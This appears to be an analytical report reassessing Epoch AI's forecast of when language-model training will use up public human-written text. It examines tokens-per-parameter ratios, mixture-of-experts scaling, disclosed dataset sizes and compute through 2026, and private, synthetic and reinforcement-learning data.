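Villalobos and colleagues consider 5x overtraining a reasonable guess. It would bring full use of the data forward by a year, to 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Their summary gives 2025 for 100x overtraining. These shifts are about the right size, because a developer who overtrains by a factor of k reaches the same dataset size with 1/k of the compute. If compute doubles every six months, that point comes 14 months earlier for 5x and 40 months earlier for 100x.

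They still used compute-optimal training as the main case, for two reasons. They were mainly interested in the most capable models, and compute-optimal training by definition gives the best model for a fixed training budget. They also observed that developers normally reserve heavy overtraining for smaller models, since it costs too much at the frontier. Meta's next large model, Llama 3.1 405B, fits this pattern. Epoch AI's table of open models lists it at 39 tokens per parameter, only about twice the Chinchilla ratio.

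### Undertraining

A developer who has used all the text can still spend more compute by undertraining a larger model, which means training it on fewer tokens per parameter than is optimal. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the gain by fixing the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and increasing the number of parameters in the Chinchilla formula. They found that undertraining could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. Achieving this would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, enough for three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

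The limit follows from the formula. In a compute-optimal model, the loss from too few parameters and the loss from too little data are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove only the first, which halves the reducible loss. Because that loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.15), halving it by ordinary scaling takes about 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. A model 100 times larger than the optimum already gains the equivalent of about 1.5 of those orders of magnitude, and one 1,000 times larger gains about 1.7.

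The compute-optimal size for 300 trillion tokens is 15 trillion parameters, so a hundredfold increase would give these models 1,500 trillion parameters, and generating each token would take 100 times as much compute. A developer might offset part of that increase by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into a single model the size of one member, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement.

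The estimate also leaves out overfitting. It counts all 300 trillion tokens as fresh text, although about three quarters are repeats, and larger models overfit repeated text sooner. In small experiments, Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million under a standard recipe. When they tuned the weight decay for each size, loss kept falling as models grew but levelled off towards a limit, as Epoch's calculation also predicts.

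Lovelace and colleagues fitted a law in which the best number of epochs falls once compute passes a certain level. In one of their examples, doubling the compute lowered it from five to three. Undertraining still helps, but a developer who has already counted on several epochs can't add its full benefit to theirs. With ordinary training methods, the gain is probably smaller than two orders of magnitude.

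### Is 20 tokens per parameter the right ratio?

The compute projection depends on the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues measured in 2022, using one kind of model and runs far smaller than those expected in 2028. Lovelace and colleagues note that the best ratio varies between studies with different datasets and training setups. Meta fitted its own scaling law for Llama 3, using runs between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an extrapolated optimum for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. In Meta's fit, the optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53, so the ratio rises slowly with compute and would be a little above 60 at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

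A bigger challenge is developers' shift to mixture-of-experts models. Chinchilla and Llama 3 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can have a trillion parameters but use only a few tens of billions, called its active parameters, for any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so N in C = 6ND counts only those, and 20 tokens per parameter may no longer be the best ratio.

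Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a single law for dense and mixture-of-experts models to more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio was about 6 tokens per active parameter for a dense model and 37 for a model with 32 experts. At 10²² FLOP, the values were 5 and 11. Models with more experts therefore need more data per active parameter, but the difference shrinks as compute grows. If the trend continued, it would disappear at around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the compute of a frontier run. The dense value is also only a quarter of Chinchilla's, which is a reason not to read much into the absolute numbers. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why the ratio rises with the number of experts, but it tests the theory on Ludziejewski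 and colleagues' results, so it adds little independent evidence.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) points in the same direction, based on separate experiments at 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. As models became sparser (that is, used a smaller share of their parameters for each token), the optimal number of active parameters fell. At fixed compute, fewer active parameters means more training tokens.

Developers also have good reason to make models sparser. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters and found that, for a given number of training operations, loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest they could assess. Hardware set the practical limit, because very sparse models use chips less efficiently.

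How far models depart from the optimum depends on whether one counts their active or total parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models grew 3.1 times a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch's table lists 400 tokens per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2, which looks like overtraining by 20x or more. Per total parameter, however, the figures are 22 and 15.5, close to the Chinchilla ratio. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) suggests that total parameters matter too. On reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter and fell on either side, while on tasks that test memory, models kept improving as the ratio fell. If the reasoning result holds for larger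 models, hundreds of tokens per active parameter may be close to optimal for a very sparse model.

Each doubling of the ratio halves the compute at which a run uses 400 trillion tokens, whether a developer chooses a higher ratio to save money or because it gives the best model. If compute doubles every six months, each halving brings the date forward by six months.

| Tokens per active parameter | Compute at full use | Change in date |
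|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | none |
| 41 (Meta's law for Llama 3) | 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 months earlier |
| 100 (5x overtraining) | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 14 months earlier |
| 400 (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 26 months earlier |

The published figure for 5x overtraining, 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is lower than the one in the table because it matches a stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

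The combined forecast would move by only about half as much, because the historical projection doesn't depend on the Chinchilla ratio. It extends the dataset sizes that developers chose, so it already reflects some overtraining. Even a ratio of 400 would bring the median forward by only about a year, to 2027.

Sparse models could also reduce the effective stock. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. Repeating data did little harm to the dense models until about 8 repetitions, but it began to harm the sparse models at 4, and at 32 they performed worse than the dense ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the harm, though no method worked as well as fresh data. If sparse models lowered the gain from repetition to 3, from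 3.9, full use of the stock would come about four months earlier.

A higher optimal ratio also leaves developers more room to use less data. Meta found that loss changed little near the optimum, and that this flat region widened as compute grew. A developer whose ideal ratio is 40 could drop to 30 when text runs short, with very little increase in loss.

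## How the forecast has held up, and the objections to it

The median date of 2028 is still more than a year away, but the projections can already be compared with nearly three years of new data on dataset sizes and training compute. If datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, the 10 trillion tokens of early 2024 would become about 110 trillion by the end of 2026. The datasets in the table below are all less than half that size.

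### Dataset sizes since 2024

The totals come from the developers. Meta reported the figure for Llama 4 and Alibaba the figure for Qwen3, and the rest are from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). The trend column shows the size the historical projection implies for the same month.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Trend | Notes |
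|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 24 trillion | includes images and video |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 24 trillion | includes synthetic text |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 31 trillion | includes synthetic text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 69 trillion | about one pass over the corpus |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 80 trillion | includes synthetic text |
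| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 80 trillion | over 15 trillion with other tokenizers |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, both from April 2025, were trained on more tokens than the trend implies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a year later, was trained on about half as many as the trend implies. The forecast counts only distinct, human-written tokens, so the real gap is somewhat wider than the table shows.

Compute probably limited these developers more than the supply of text did, so the slowdown doesn't show that they ran out of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × active parameters × training tokens), a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It already trained on 673 tokens per active parameter (21 per total parameter), and training on more data with the same compute would have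 required a smaller model. Its training data was also only about a third of the 100 trillion distinct tokens that the forecast treats as usable.

Open models are still getting larger. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. At K2's ratio of training tokens to total parameters, K3 would need 43 trillion tokens.

The leading closed developers disclose much less, and even open developers say little about what their totals contain. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models against 24 criteria. Of these models, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only three met the criterion for the mix of subject areas, and only two met the criterion for training compute. In 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases, the newer model met fewer criteria than the older one. Outsiders can therefore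 usually learn how many tokens an open model was trained on, but seldom how many of those tokens were written by people.

### Training compute

For closed models, the best evidence is an outside estimate of compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites an October 2026 New York Times article that said OpenAI used nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. Parekh notes that the Times based its numbers on Epoch AI's estimates. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI called it its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs.

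That is a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which "Will We Run Out of Data?" projected that a compute-optimal run would use the whole effective stock, and a sixth of the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP it gave for 5x overtraining. If compute doubles every six months from September 2026, the largest run will pass the lower figure around the end of 2027 and the higher one in mid-2029. The paper projected 2027 for the lower figure and 2028 for the higher, so compute is up to about a year behind its schedule.

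In 2025, OpenAI departed from its pattern of greatly increasing compute with each GPT generation, which may explain part of the delay. Earlier generations each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 instead used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI reached 10²⁷ FLOP a generation later.

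A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 129 trillion at 100. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 673 tokens per active parameter, it would need 335 trillion, slightly more than Epoch AI's published estimate of the effective stock. The resulting model would have about 500 billion active parameters, ten times as many as DeepSeek's, and would be expensive to serve. If OpenAI spent part of the compute on training that doesn't use a large text dataset, all three token figures are too high. Full use of the stock by the end of 2026 is therefore possible but unlikely, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out from the compute figure alone.

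### Epoch AI's later estimates

In August 2024, two months after the new forecast, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered electric power, chip production, data, and the minimum time each training step takes. With text alone, it expected growth to hit a "data wall" in about five years, at up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This calculation counts all 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web once, unfiltered. The result is close to the forecast's because the forecast keeps only a fifth of the text but gains a factor of 3.9 from repetition, and these two adjustments nearly cancel out.

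The August report gave images and video a much larger role than the June paper did. It assumed that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, which adds more than 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for quality, repetition and audio, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

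The top of that range depends on several favourable assumptions holding at once. In Epoch AI's illustration, the web holds 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video, the total doubles by 2030, a fifth remains after filtering, and developers train on it for ten epochs. The report's summary puts the indexed web at "500T words", but its section on data puts it at 500 trillion tokens, which matches the June paper.

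Epoch AI concluded that power and chips would limit training before data did, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 800 trillion tokens, roughly twice the effective stock of text. The conclusion therefore depends on images and video being a good substitute for text, and Epoch AI acknowledged that there was little research on this.

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still projected that frontier training runs could use up all public human text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. But it judged that the data problem "should be surmountable" with synthetic data, images and video. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which is a reason for some caution about its optimism, although the authors state that the conclusions are their own.

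The report estimated that datasets had grown 2.7 times a year, slightly faster than the June 2024 estimate. But it suggested that growth in human-written data could slow as developers moved compute into training models to reason. The table above fits that view. It also weakens the historical projection, which makes up half of the combined forecast.

### Private data

A common objection is that public text is a tiny part of the world's data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that developers have trained, evaluated and deployed AI on less than 0.01% of all data. By its estimate, more than 180 zettabytes remain unused and the total doubles every two years. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds networks for sharing private data, so it has a stake in the argument.

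Very little of those 180 zettabytes can be text. At 4 bytes per token, the text on the whole indexed web comes to about 2 petabytes. Even 0.01% of 180 zettabytes is 18 exabytes, or 9,000 times as much as the indexed web holds. Epoch estimates that private text on closed platforms and in messages comes to about 7 petabytes, enough to delay full use by only a year and a half.

OpenMined's chatbot figures are a better challenge to the forecast. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt is 50 tokens long (an assumption, since OpenMined gives no length), that is about 45 trillion tokens a year, nearly half of the distinct web text that the forecast counts as usable. OpenAI already holds these prompts, so competition between companies, which the forecasters expected to keep private text out of reach, would not stop OpenAI from using them. Privacy is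 still an obstacle, and many prompts are repetitive or contain text pasted from the web, so the useful amount is probably far smaller.

OpenMined also argues that models increasingly look up private or current information when they answer questions. For example, a hospital can let a model read patient records without adding them to its training data. This makes the model more useful to the hospital, but it doesn't supply the larger pretraining dataset that the forecast is about.

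### Data quality

A token count also doesn't measure how much a model learns from each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in data contributed to progress between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens, to the far larger UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction loss isn't comparable across datasets.

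At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent.

Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained with twelve times the compute should use √12, or about 3.5, times as many tokens. A twelvefold saving in compute therefore means that one token of the 2025 data is as useful for training as about 3.5 tokens of the 2019 data. If the whole stock improved by that factor, it would last only about 1.4 years longer as datasets grow. The forecast already includes some of this gain, because it assumes that developers discard 60% to 90% of web text.

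Frontier models may also gain less from careful data selection. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of Astra's estimated compute, and the pair warn that small models benefit most because they have so little capacity. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and filtering too strictly would force its developer to train on the remaining text dozens of times.

The experiment could also be a reason to worry about data. If better datasets produced most of the gains in pretraining, progress will suffer when developers can neither enlarge the datasets nor filter them much better. Patel and Han say that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data adds little, though they have no particular reason to expect that and didn't test it.

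### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data was most promising where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. They were less sure about other areas. A model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing and get worse, a problem known as model collapse.

Epoch AI's August 2024 report set out the case for training on synthetic data. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a developer can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. A model can also produce better answers by working step by step. Epoch AI had estimated that this takes ten times as much compute per answer and improves quality as much as ten times more training compute would.

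That gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for synthetic data. Suppose a model with N parameters writes D tokens of training data for a successor with ten times its training compute. Writing them takes 2ND operations, or 20ND with the extra reasoning. The successor has about 3.2N parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N × D operations, or about 19ND. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. At the usual growth rate, that is a delay of only six months. But Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and noted that quality may stop improving if the checks are unreliable.

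Reinforcement learning has since become the clearest example of the approach. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens during training, or roughly 100,000 for each human one. The generated tokens are less useful than the same amount of new human text, because the model produces them from what it has already learned and the grades add only a little new information. Still, a developer can use a great deal of compute for this kind of training without a larger text dataset.

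Synthetic text is now common in pretraining too. A.X K2's developers generated some with their own models and some with stronger open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, a quarter of it web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is solutions to mathematics problems, reasoning about code, plans, games and rewritten text. But DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated text from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. Developers seem to trust synthetic data when they control how it is made.

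This is good evidence that synthetic data helps, but weaker evidence that it can replace human text at the frontier. When a developer generates data with a stronger model, as A.X K2's developer did, some of the benefit comes from the human text that the stronger model was trained on. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. Epoch AI also cites early work from 2025 that compared reinforcement learning with training on a larger model's output. It takes this work as a sign that models may struggle to generate data beyond what they have already learned. Mathematics and coding are largely no longer limited by human text, but it is uncertain how many other subjects will follow.

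### The case for a shortage

Some prominent people think the shortage has already begun. OpenMined quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI training has exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world has reached "peak data". The disclosed datasets don't support Musk's claim, since the largest in the table is well under half of the distinct text that Epoch counts as usable. Sutskever's phrase is easier to defend if it means the supply of good public text has stopped growing quickly.

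Villalobos and colleagues forecast when AI training would use up one resource, human-written text, and thought that developers would probably find ways around the bottleneck. It is a mistake to read 2028 as the date when AI progress stops, or to think that continued progress in 2026 refutes the forecast.

Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) makes a more detailed argument for a shortage. Depue writes that only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist, and that developers are also running short of hard problems for reinforcement learning. If the 300 trillion figure comes from Epoch, it includes the gain from training on the same text more than once. There would then be only about a third as much distinct text, which would strengthen Depue's case.

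Much of the data Depue wants was never on the web, including undocumented procedures, company records and practical knowledge in people's heads. Depue thinks if developers had equally good data, models would be as good at accounting, and at many medical and legal tasks, as they are at software engineering. The essay offers no experiment to support this, and better training methods might close some of the gap. But if Depue is right, even a web ten times larger would not fix these weaknesses, and synthetic data would help only where someone could check the results.

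New data of this kind is expensive. Depue estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects total spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. To reach that from $7 billion, spending would have to nearly double every year. Epoch's forecast leaves out these costs because it treats text as free until a single training run has used all of it. If Depue's current figure is roughly right, developers are already paying heavily for specialised data, years before the median date for full use of public text.
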